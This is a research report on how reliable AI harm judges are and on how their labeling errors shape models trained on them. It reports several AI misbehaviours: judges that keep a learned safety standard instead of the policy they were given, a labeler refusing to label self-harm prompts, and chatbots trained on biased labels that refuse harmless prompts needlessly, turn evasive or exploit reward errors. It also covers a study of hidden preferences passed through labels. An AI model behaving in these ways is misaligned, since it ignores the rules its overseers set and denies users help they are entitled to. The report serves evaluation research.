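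Judges can also make the opposite error and label a substantive answer as a refusal. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that a judge had labeled as refusals, and at least two of them found a substantive answer in 136 responses (27%). The judge made this mistake especially often with two small models that tended to write long, hedged answers, so those models looked more restrictive than they were.

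Newer judges do better when the question is purely descriptive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, asked GPT-5.5 to classify 100 responses to harmful requests. Its kappa with human labels was 0.86 for whether the chatbot had complied fully, partly or not at all, and 0.93 for whether a refusal contained an apology. It was less reliable, at 0.61, on whether a refusal also provided a useful alternative. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest relying more on specific questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, than on asking a judge which of two responses is safer.

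## Errors that follow safety rules, language and specialist subject

Editing a sentence of an AI judge's instructions and rerunning the labelling changes the standard of harm only if the judge applies the new sentence. Supporters of AI labels argue that developers can change the standard this way, but a judge that still applies a standard learned in training will make the same kind of error wherever that standard differs from the written one. The learned standard may also work better for some subjects and languages than for others.

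### Thirteen judges and two altered policies

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges follow a safety policy that departs from the usual one. The 13 judges ranged from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Tiny Aya, a 3-billion-parameter model. Three of them, Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, were trained specifically to classify unsafe content.

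The main test set contained 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Professional annotators recorded whether each request touched on misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, or violence and hate, and how severe it was. Neutral questions usually counted as low severity. Under the base policy, only high-severity requests are unsafe. The annotations let the researchers alter the policy and work out the new correct labels without asking anyone to label the requests again. They tried two alterations:

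- The swapped policy makes everything about self-harm safe and everything about sex unsafe.
- The strict policy makes any mention of the five subjects unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm.

The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. Changing too few verdicts can lower accuracy by about this much. Suppose a judge is right about all 1,000 requests under the old policy, and the new policy changes the correct label for 150 of them. If the judge changes only 50 verdicts, at least 100 are now wrong, and accuracy falls by at least 10 percentage points.

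Real judges start with some errors, so comparing 5% with 15% probably overstates the problem. If a judge wrongly flagged a neutral question about sex under the base policy, the same verdict is already right under the swapped policy and doesn't need to change. The fall in accuracy is better evidence because accuracy depends only on whether the final verdicts are right.

The judges' accuracy under the base policy changed by no more than about 0.02 when they could not read the policy. Checking a judge against human labels under an ordinary safety policy therefore doesn't show whether it follows the policy, because a judge that ignored the policy would do about as well.

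### Learned standards or misunderstanding

A judge could fail to follow a new policy because it doesn't understand the policy or the requests. Alloula and colleagues tested this by giving the judges an absurd policy that counted only mentions of ball sports as unsafe. On 240 short exchanges about ball sports, other sports and subjects such as photosynthesis, most judges were right more than 95% of the time, so they could follow a strange rule when it had nothing to do with harm.

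The researchers then applied the ball-sports policy to the original requests. None of them mentions sport, so the correct verdict is always "safe", even for a dangerous request. Most judges managed this, but Tiny Aya and the Claude models got 15% to 45% of the requests wrong, and Nemotron Safety Guard also did poorly. Developers may well want a chatbot to resist an instruction to treat dangerous requests as safe, but this resistance is an error in a judge that is supposed to apply someone else's policy.

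In another test, the judges sorted requests into classes 1 and 2 under the same boundaries, with no mention of safety. They changed more than twice as many verdicts when the policies were altered. The table shows their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on the two classes, on which guessing scores about 50%.

| Material and policy | "Safe" or "unsafe" | Class 1 or 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
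| Requests, base policy | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Requests, swapped policy | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Requests, strict policy | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Requests with replies, base policy | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Requests with replies, swapped policy | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Requests with replies, strict policy | 68.4% | 49.4% |

The second row is the best evidence that judges stick to a learned standard. Misunderstanding can't easily explain the errors, because the judges regained the lost accuracy once the labels no longer referred to safety, even though the requests and boundaries stayed the same.

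The strict policy fits this account less well. The class labels hardly helped when the judges assessed requests alone, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing when they assessed replies. Changing more verdicts does not improve accuracy if the wrong ones change. Across all the datasets, however, the class labels gave higher accuracy in eight of ten comparisons under altered policies.

The two prompts also differed in more than their labels. In the safety version, a judge had to assess a request's severity and then convert that into a verdict, and swapping the policy meant describing all self-harm content as low severity. The class version listed what belonged in each class. Some of the improvement may come from this plainer layout, although the layout made little difference under the base policy.

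Developers can't use agreement with human labels to find a judge that will follow their policy. Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between a judge's accuracy and how readily it changes its verdicts. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most adaptable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Specialized safety training doesn't guarantee adaptability either, since Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard did poorly even on the sports exchanges. The researchers do not list GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which OpenAI trained to label content under a given policy, among the judges that failed there. This hints that such training helps, but the evidence comes from only one model.

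### Whose definition of toxicity

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) of the California Institute of Technology found AI judges more responsive to definitions, though not reliably so. They tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, mainly on five collections of online posts, each with its own definition of "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". Their plain-language summary, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example "you are awful at this". The remark might count as toxic in an online game, where it insults another player, but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

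When the models were given only a label's name, their average accuracy in labeling posts was 80.3%. Adding the correct definition raised it to 82.0%. Definitions, worked examples and automatically refined prompts together corrected only 34.8% of the models' original errors. The errors made with the most confidence were corrected least often, at 21% for confidence above 90%, compared with about 52% for confidence between 60% and 70%.

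Those figures also imply that the prompts introduced errors. About 19.7% of the original labels were wrong, so correcting 34.8% of them would raise accuracy by almost 7 percentage points if nothing else changed. No type of prompt raised average accuracy by even 2 points, so the added instructions must have changed roughly 5% or more of all labels from correct to wrong. Self-correction in mathematics similarly turns right answers into wrong ones.

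The researchers then gave the models definitions from the wrong collections. A narrow definition of hate speech from Twitter changed 23.1% of the labels, about twice as many as the correct definition did, and the models flagged too few posts by 12 points. With a broad definition from gaming, they flagged too many by 13 points. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so a developer could not have detected the mismatch from it.

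This doesn't necessarily contradict Alloula and colleagues, whose judges changed only about 5% of their verdicts. Casanova and colleagues measured changes from labels given without any definition, and they don't report how many labels should have changed, so 23.1% could be too few or too many. The two studies also used different material, and safety training may make a model's judgments about self-harm harder to change than its judgments about insults in a game.

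The human labels used as the standard of comparison are also less certain here. A definition from a collection of comments on Fox News articles gave an average accuracy of 82.6%, slightly better than the correct definitions. Perhaps the people who labeled the posts did not follow their own collection's definition very closely. In that case, following it perfectly would lower a model's score.

Casanova and colleagues offer a way to check in advance, without human labels, for a mismatch between a model's definition of toxicity and a collection's. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how close the explanation was in meaning to the collection's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between collections. Measures of whether a model had memorised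 the posts showed no such correlation with accuracy. The check is too weak a predictor to be the only basis for choosing a judge.

### Violence and regulated advice

The judges' learned standards overlap more on some subjects than on others. The six judges described in the opening section agreed fairly well about violent and other overt harms, but no better than chance about advice in areas such as finance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested whether each judge gave consistent verdicts across languages. They translated responses from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and compared each judge's verdicts on the six versions. The advice set had 300 requests, about matters such as credit scores, visas and hiring, and the set on overt harms had 56.

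| Judge | Advice: same verdict | Advice: alpha | Overt harm: same verdict | Overt harm: alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.04% | 0.58 | 93.82% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.07% | 0.51 | 97.39% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.25% | 0.46 | 94.67% | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.75% | 0.29 | 95.47% | 0.75 |
| Command A | 98.67% | 0.09 | 94.62% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | – | 84.61% | 0.50 |

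Command A's raw agreement across languages on advice was 98.67%, but its alpha was only 0.09. These two figures imply that it gave its less common verdict only about 13 times in 1,800, and seldom to the same response in several languages, so almost all of its agreement came from repeating the common verdict. GPT-4o mini, which had also written all the responses, gave every one the same verdict, so its alpha is undefined. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest raw agreement on advice but the highest alpha, because it used both verdicts often enough for its consistency to be informative.

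These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human labels, so their results can't show which judge, if any, was right about the advice.

The difference between subjects also partly reflects the types of response being judged. GPT-4o mini mostly refused requests about violence and similar harms, and recognising a refusal is easier than deciding whether a prediction of someone's credit score needs a warning. The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts in English and Hindi and found a response that it labelled unsafe in Hindi for lacking warnings but safe in English, even though the English version also lacked them. They concluded that Gemini was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. If other judges share this weakness, they will tend to miss harm in professional advice, where the harm often comes from an omission.

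The researchers also had each advice response rewritten in ten ways, for example more formally or with the conclusion first. Gemini gave matching safety verdicts in 77.9% of comparisons, with an alpha of 0.34. Some of the differences in verdict may have been reasonable, because one rewrite strengthened the response's endorsement and another made it more cautious, and overconfidence can make advice less safe.

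AI judges may each be consistently biased on advice, but in different directions. GPT-4 was more lenient than human raters about advice on sensitive subjects, while Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the regulated advice unsafe.

### Refusals to people in distress

In mental health, AI judges agree with people fairly well when they apply specific criteria, as they did when rating replies to users showing signs of psychosis. They agree less when the question requires more interpretation.

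In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) designed refusals that decline a dangerous request and also offer support. A psychology PhD student and a business informatics student each rated 50 answers to requests about suicide, drugs, violence, weapons and sexual crimes. Neither saw the other's ratings or the AI judge's. The judge, Qwen 3.5 397B, agreed closely with both on whether an answer refused and whether it mentioned a helpline or other resource.

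The raters also scored psychological grounding, meaning the use of a recognisable strategy such as validating the person's feelings. On this five-point scale, the judge's scores were on average 0.94 points higher than the psychology student's and 0.56 points higher than the other rater's. The judge gave high scores to some short refusals that were mostly a safety statement and a list of resources, while one rater gave them the lowest or nearly the lowest score.

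The judge gave consistently higher scores than both human raters, but kappa would not have revealed this. On psychological grounding, the two raters had a kappa of only 0.20 with each other, and the judge's kappas with them were 0.26 and 0.18. By that measure, the judge looks about as good as a third human rater.

It is less clear that the judge's scores were too high. Barmina and colleagues suggest that the raters may have compared answers with psychological theory in general, whereas the judge scored them against what one could reasonably do with a short message and no context. The judge may also have favoured the answers because a smaller Qwen model wrote them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it had only 50 answers and two raters who barely agreed. The researchers sensibly use the judge only to compare systems and advise caution about its absolute scores.

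A judge that rewards models simply for refusing could also rank mental-health chatbots wrongly. In *PsychEthicsBench*, Shen, Fong and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 2,612 open questions based on Australian professional ethics, including confidentiality and false claims to be a clinician. Llama 3 8B refused 38% of the questions and met the ethical criteria in 60% of its responses, while Qwen 2.5 14B refused 18% and met them in 85%. However, GPT-5 mini assigned both the refusal labels and the ethical ones, so these results don't show how well its judgments agree with those of clinicians.

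### Language and culture

In *RTP-LX*, the broadest multilingual comparison of models with people, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues tested ten models in May 2024, all now outdated, on toxic text in 28 languages, with roughly 1,100 prompts for each language. Professional translators adapted sentences from the American website Reddit and replaced cultural references where necessary. For most languages, the researchers added 50 to 100 prompts about local sensitivities that contained no swearing and were hard to translate. In Thailand, for example, even a neutral question about a monarch's role could lead to a response that offends some readers.

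Native speakers rated each text for overall toxicity and seven specific harms. Their average weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes near-misses less, was 0.62. No model came close to human performance. Of all the models, Llama Guard had the highest raw agreement with people but ranked almost last on kappa, where GPT-4 Turbo was clearly the best.

Models were fairly good at detecting violence, sexual content and insults but poor at detecting bias, attacks on identity and microaggressions (subtle slights against a group). They tended to give higher harm scores than people did. They also often used a three-point scale as if it had only two points, so they overlooked text that was harmful only in context. False alarm rates on harmless text ranged from almost zero for Llama Guard to about 40% for Gemma 2B.

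GPT-4, by contrast, was stricter about stereotypes than the human raters of the LaMDA conversations. Those raters were American crowdworkers, whereas de Wynter and colleagues used native speakers who rated each harm separately. Whether an AI judge seems too strict or too lenient about prejudice may depend as much on which raters the developer compares it with as on the judge itself.

Agreement was also lower, by up to about 10%, in languages with less text online. But Meta had evaluated the Llama models only in English and described other languages as outside their intended use. Newer judges probably do better, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 still agreed with Zhou, Yao and colleagues' annotator somewhat less in Chinese than in English.

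A judge's accuracy in one language also doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in another. Alloula and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of their judges in Korean but seventh in Japanese. The six judges in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiment agreed with one another less about overt harm in Hindi (alpha = 0.48) and Telugu (0.42) than in English (0.60). Some of that difference could come from Google Translate, which produced the translations.

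A developer can apparently teach a judge a new word more easily than a new rule about self-harm. Alloula and colleagues used 194 English requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, which many judges' training data would not have included. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations gave no consistent benefit for the requests in other languages, probably because the judges could already interpret most of the local terms.

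Government institutes have also begun checking AI judges across languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a project led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with partners including Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people then reviewed its verdicts. The institutes concluded that the judge was promising as a baseline but that people still had to check subtle harms and mixed signals, such as a warning followed by partial instructions for the harmful act. Responses of that kind appeared in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili.

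The reviewers had to record their reasons whenever they disagreed with the judge, so they seem to have seen its label before settling on their own. This could inflate agreement, because an unsure reviewer may defer to the judge, especially when disagreeing means writing an explanation. Most languages also had few reviewers and little cross-checking. Disagreements from this kind of review are useful for finding a judge's mistakes, but the agreement rate is weaker evidence than it would be if reviewers had labeled the items before seeing the judge's labels.

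Models can keep their cultural defaults even when directly instructed otherwise. Shen and colleagues told chatbots to answer in an Australian context, but nearly all of them sometimes referred to American institutions or services, such as a US suicide hotline. The study didn't test AI judges, but a judge trained on similar text may apply American assumptions in the same way.

The table brings together the evidence on drift, including the effect of apologies from the previous section.

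| Kind of content | Direction of drift | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content judged under an unusual safety policy | Towards the learned standard, which means missed cases if the policy is stricter and false alarms if it is looser | Fairly strong: 13 judges and human annotations, but few altered policies |
| Violence, insults and sexual content | Towards higher harm scores in models from 2024, with no clear direction since | Moderate: 28 languages, but old models |
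| Advice on sensitive or regulated subjects | Depends on the judge: GPT-4 was lenient, Claude Haiku 4.5 strict | Weak on direction, because few comparisons involve people |
| Psychological quality of refusals | Towards higher scores than people give | Weak: one judge, 50 answers and two raters who seldom agreed |
| Bias, stereotypes and microaggressions | Towards missed cases in 28 languages, but towards false alarms for GPT-4 in English | Mixed, and mostly from models of 2024 |
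| Languages other than English | Lower agreement, with no consistent direction | Moderate for lower agreement, weak for direction |
| Responses that apologise | Towards "safer" in most judges | Strong for judges from 2024, less so for newer ones |

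## What labeling errors do to a model trained on them

Models trained on imperfect labels can still perform well. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the AI labels matched crowdworkers' choices in only about 70% of pairs. Yet people rated the chatbot trained on the AI labels harmless more often than one trained on the crowdworkers' own labels (88% against 76%).

The preference models trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels predicted new human choices almost equally well. That makes the puzzle smaller, but it doesn't explain why the AI labels led to a clearly safer chatbot. The explanation depends on whether the labeling errors were random or leaned in one direction.

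### Random flips and a constant bonus

The calculation here is this report's own. Suppose people prefer the safer of two responses with probability p, and a labeler flips a random share e of their labels. The safer response gets the winning label when people prefer it and the label survives, or when people reject it and the label flips:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

The best labeler in Lee and colleagues' harm tests agreed with people on 72% of pairs, so its error rate e is 0.28 if its errors are random. If people prefer the safer of two responses 80% of the time, this labeler picks it 63% of the time. A preference model trained on those labels scores the safer response about 0.5 points higher, instead of the 1.4 points it would learn from human labels, but still ranks it first. The order reverses only when e is above one half.

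Random errors still make a preference harder to detect because they weaken it. When e is 0.28, a developer needs at least five times as many labels to establish the order with the same confidence (1 / (1 − 2e)², or about 5.2).

Suppose the labeler makes no random errors but favours apologies, as many judges did in the earlier tests. Under the preference model's formula, a dangerous response that scores 1 point below a safe one has a 27% chance of being preferred. If only the dangerous response apologises, and the labeler always adds 1.5 points for an apology, the dangerous response scores half a point higher and is preferred 62% of the time. With more of these labels, the preference model estimates the same wrong ranking with less uncertainty.

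A bias like this may barely affect the agreement rate. If only one pair in twenty has an apology in just one response, the bias can change at most 5% of the labels. But reinforcement learning rewards the chatbot for apologising on every prompt, so a feature that was rare in the labeled pairs can become common in the trained model's responses.

When labels wrongly reward a feature, the damage depends on the feature. Suppose they give a bonus for apologies. Once every response contains an apology, the bonus no longer affects which response scores higher, and the remaining differences in reward favour safer content again. A bonus for refusals does more damage because a refusal replaces the answer.

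A bias towards caution could also explain Lee and colleagues' result, because their harmless rate did not penalise refusals. That rate alone can't distinguish such a bias from random errors that averaged out.

The random-flip formula predicts that labels wrong more than half the time will teach a chatbot to prefer harm. In *RLCD*, a preference model trained on the larger LLaMA labeler's labels agreed with crowdworkers less often than chance, but Yang and colleagues report that the resulting chatbot was still reasonably good at avoiding harm. The larger labeler's disagreements with people were therefore probably not just random flips of correct labels. The chatbot trained on the smaller labeler's labels did poorly.

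### Does closer agreement produce a better model?

Lee and colleagues tested this with the two summarising models described earlier, which differed only in the labeling prompt. Labels from the plain prompt matched human choices 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.0% for labels from the detailed prompt, which also asked for written reasoning. The model trained with the detailed prompt's labels had a 59% win rate over the other model, or 55% after an adjustment for length.

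Lee and colleagues suggest that small gains in agreement may noticeably improve the final model, but caution that they compared only two models. Of the two preference models, the one trained on the labels with higher agreement was less accurate. A single comparison cannot show whether agreement or preference model accuracy better predicts the final model's quality.

In their experiment with a smaller labeler, a 15-point loss in agreement apparently did little damage to the trained model, even though a 2-point gain had seemed to help. Replacing the largest PaLM 2 labeler with the smallest cut agreement on summaries from 78.0% to 62.7%, but the trained model's win rate over the baseline fell only from 71% to 68%. That difference was not statistically significant, and after adjusting for length the win rate was 59% in both cases.

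The kind of error may explain the contrast. The smallest labeler often chose whichever summary came second. Averaging over both orders turns this bias into a weak label instead of a consistent preference for one type of summary. The detailed prompt, by contrast, told the labeler to consider coherence, accuracy and coverage, which could change what the labels rewarded. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits another of their results. The preference model trained on the smallest labeler's labels matched human choices 66.4% of the time, more often than the labels themselves did, as it should if random errors average out. However, the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

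Large amounts of random error can still hurt a model trained on the labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, flipped 40% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data at random and then restored the correct label for a random fifth of the pairs, leaving about 32% of the labels wrong. They trained a small model using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot from labeled pairs without a separate preference model.

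GPT-4o mini compared the results with reference responses from the dataset. The starting model won 44% of the time, the model trained on the mixed labels 55%, and a model trained on all the correct labels 68%. Training on the mixed labels therefore still improved the model, but only about half as much as training on the correct ones. By the calculation above, making up for a 32% error rate would take almost eight times as many labels.

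### Labels that change refusals but not safety

Few newer experiments train models on human and AI harm labels side by side. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) makes a similar comparison, but between two automated ways of labeling the same 443 response pairs, both using Llama 3.3 70B. In one, the model chose the better response directly. In the other, it answered factual questions, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the response was a refusal, and eight fixed rules turned its answers into a label.

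The two methods disagreed on 93 pairs, or 21%. The researchers trained the same model five times on each set of labels and tested how often it refused.

| Share of prompts refused | Rule-based labels | Judge's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones | 40.5% | 45.6% |
| Toxic prompts | 85.0% | 84.8% |

Training on the judge's labels produced about 5 points more needless refusals and no detectable change on toxic prompts. A developer who tested the model only on toxic prompts would have concluded that the choice of labels made no difference.

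The direction of the effect makes sense because most of the pairs set a helpful answer against a needless refusal, and reversing the label on such a pair rewards the refusal. But Lyu and Rahmani selected pairs that their rules could decide, so the experiment does not show that rules are better in general. They also detected refusals by matching patterns in the text, which doesn't show whether the other responses were safe or useful.

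A labeler can also distort training data by failing to label some of it. On a separate test of 200 prompts, Llama answered the factual questions for 96% of them. In the other eight cases it refused or offered support instead. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so one of the most sensitive categories lost more than a third of its labels.

### Training for too long

The longer a chatbot trains against a preference model, the more chances it has to learn replies that the preference model wrongly scores highly. Bai and colleagues saw this in Constitutional AI, where over-trained models became too harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen.

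This looks like the effect of a constant bonus for warm words. They probably made a response look better in many of the labeled pairs, and a chatbot can add them to almost any response.

The researchers tried several remedies:

- They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive responses. This can offset a bias directly, but only after someone has noticed it.
- They used the labeler's probabilities instead of converting each label to 0 or 1, which gave much better results. A hard label treats a near-tie as if it were an obvious case.
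- For labels based on written reasoning, they tried a looser limit on the probabilities before settling on 40% to 60%. A range of 20% to 80% helped only slightly. Without any limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.
- They drew on 16 principles instead of one.

Limiting the probabilities reduces how much the preference model learns from a label that favours the wrong response, and therefore how much reward the chatbot can gain by exploiting the error, but it doesn't correct the label. Using 16 principles can cancel mistakes caused by the wording of one of them, but not a bias that the labeler shows under all of them. Bai and colleagues judged most of these improvements by reading samples, so it is hard to know how large they were.

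Models can be over-trained on human labels too. The chatbot trained on human harm labels seems to have become more evasive as training went on.

### Responses that people preferred but found less satisfactory

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured a similar decline more closely in *HRLAIF*. They had ChatGPT label responses to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, then used the labels to train a 13-billion-parameter model. People checked a sample of 500 pairs from each main category. ChatGPT's labels were right for 78% of pairs on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. On problems with a correct answer, ChatGPT tended to reward detail and style instead of correctness.

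The researchers then had ChatGPT check responses to mathematics and multiple-choice questions against known answers, which raised label accuracy to 80% and 82%, respectively. They also added about 1,000 pairs in which a harmless rewrite was ranked above a harmful response. GPT-4 had identified the harmful responses, with roughly 88% accuracy in a human check.

Three reviewers assessed responses to 240 new prompts. They judged whether each response was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and actually helpful, and compared it with the model's response before reinforcement learning. In the table, a win rate above 50% means reviewers tended to prefer the trained model.

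| Model | Satisfactory responses | Win rate against the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | – |
| ChatGPT's labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| ChatGPT's labels, midway | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| ChatGPT's labels, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Improved labels, midway | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Midway through training on ChatGPT's labels, a model gave fewer satisfactory responses than before, yet people preferred its new responses to its old ones. Li and colleagues found that the preferred responses mostly added detail to ones that had already been good. The added detail also introduced errors. For example, when a user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the trained model added a long and partly inaccurate commentary.

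The drop midway amounts to 11 of 240 responses, which could be chance. But the model's average score on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while its reward kept rising. With the improved labels, the average score stayed at 47.3 after the same number of steps.

The effect of better labels was uneven. Satisfaction on multiple-choice questions rose from 60% before training to 75%, but on mathematics it stayed at 25% despite much more accurate labels. Each category had only about 20 prompts, so neither result is very precise.

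Harm measurements alone would not have shown the decline. On a test of toxic prompts about minority groups, the share of toxic responses fell from 1.84% to 0.76% with ChatGPT's original labels and to 0.61% with the improved ones. Satisfaction on safety prompts rose from 90% to 95% and 100%, respectively, though each 5-point increase probably reflects a single response.

The main remedy also has limited use for harm. Li and colleagues improved the labels by checking answers against an outside source of truth, but most judgments of harm have no such source.

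### A small model that collapsed

Training can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the labels. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B, which is about a sixth the size of Anthropic's model. Llama criticised and revised its own replies to harmful prompts, and Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the resulting conversations. Zhang then trained it with DPO on about 5,000 pairs of replies, with GPT-4o choosing the less harmful reply in each pair.

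The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The model's average score on a test of general conversation fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by 1 point, compared with 0.2 points in the first.

The model had also started to repeat polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang traced this collapse to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate. GPT-4o's labels did not cause the problem, but they were poorly suited to fixing it. When responses are judged only on harm, repetition doesn't count against them, and if both responses in a pair repeat themselves, choosing between them can't discourage it.

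Zhang concludes that self-improvement may work only in larger models. One run with one model can't establish that, particularly since Zhang also suggests cleaning the revisions might have prevented the collapse. The run does show that a developer should read the revisions as well as check the labels.

### Combining human and AI labels

Developers can use both human and AI labels, but simply pooling them may not improve the model. Lee and colleagues trained a summarising model on both and found no improvement over human labels alone. The model trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained only on human labels, and the difference was not statistically significant.

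Xia and colleagues instead used the human labels to estimate and remove the errors in the AI labels. On pairs that have both, they calculate the training loss (the quantity that training tries to minimise) once with each kind of label. The difference is an estimate of how much the AI labels distort training, and they subtract it from the loss on the AI-labeled data:

corrected loss = loss on AI-labeled pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, on pairs with both)

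They also reweight the human-labeled pairs if the responses in those pairs came from a different source. This follows the same principle as using a small human sample to correct a judge's estimate of a harm rate.

In the test with 40% random flips, this correction raised the win rate from 55% to 67%, close to the 68% reached with all the correct labels. But the noisy labels may have contributed very little. Their correlation with the correct labels is only 0.2, and by the earlier formula for estimating a harm rate, a judge with that correlation would save about 4% of human labels. A model trained only on the fifth of the pairs with correct labels might have done nearly as well, but the comparison did not include one.

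Another option is to send people only the items that most need human labels. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues built a router that assigns each item to a person or a model, and they report better annotation quality. This can work when errors cluster. In an invented example, a judge mislabels 5% of 800 ordinary pairs and 45% of 200 pairs about sensitive advice, for a total of 130 errors. If people correctly relabel 200 pairs chosen at random, about 104 errors remain. If they relabel the 200 sensitive pairs instead, 40 remain. But the developer has to know where the judge is weak, and a low agreement rate doesn't show that unless people have checked each category.

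*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measured how often several labeling methods matched trusted human labels for general response quality. On questions with uncontroversial answers, people working without AI tools matched the trusted labels 81% of the time, compared with 87% for a model guided by people and 93% when the model also saw relevant earlier examples. On subjective questions, which many judgments of harm resemble, the figures were 76%, 77% and 84%, so a model with human guidance alone had almost no advantage over people working without AI tools.

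### Errors shared by the labeler and the evaluator

An automated test will not reveal a labeling error if the evaluator makes the same error. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies contain obvious harm and another 10% leave out an essential warning, an omission that both the labeler and the evaluator miss. Training cuts the first kind to 1% and leaves the second unchanged. The test shows harm falling from 10% to 1%, when it actually fell from 20% to 11%.

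One of Xia and colleagues' other tests has this weakness. A small Qwen model supplied the AI labels, and a larger Qwen model stood in for people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction raised the win rate from 72% to 79%, but the larger model also judged the final responses, so the result shows that the correction brought the chatbot closer to that model's preferences, not that people would like its responses better.

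Using a different model as the evaluator may not be enough to catch labeling errors. *TaP* (2025) reports that AI labelers agreed with one another on general preferences more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among people. Some of this agreement may reflect shared accuracy, but models can also share biases, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish between them.

Automated evaluators can also reach the opposite conclusion from people. Yang and colleagues compared story outlines from two models, one trained on the larger LLaMA's labels and the other trained by their own method. GPT-4 preferred the first model's outlines 64% of the time, while human raters slightly preferred the second model's.

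Some biases would be hard to find even by reading the labeled pairs. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) instructed a judge model to love a particular animal and had it choose between sequences of numbers. Training another model on those choices alone could shift its favourite animal, although the effect was uneven.

Human evaluation helps, but the result depends on what reviewers are asked. Tencent's reviewers shared some of ChatGPT's preference for detailed responses when they compared two responses, and the decline appeared only when they judged whether each response was satisfactory. A developer can also count apologies, refusals and stock phrases before and after training. A sharp rise doesn't prove that the labels were biased, but reviewers can use it to decide which responses to read first.
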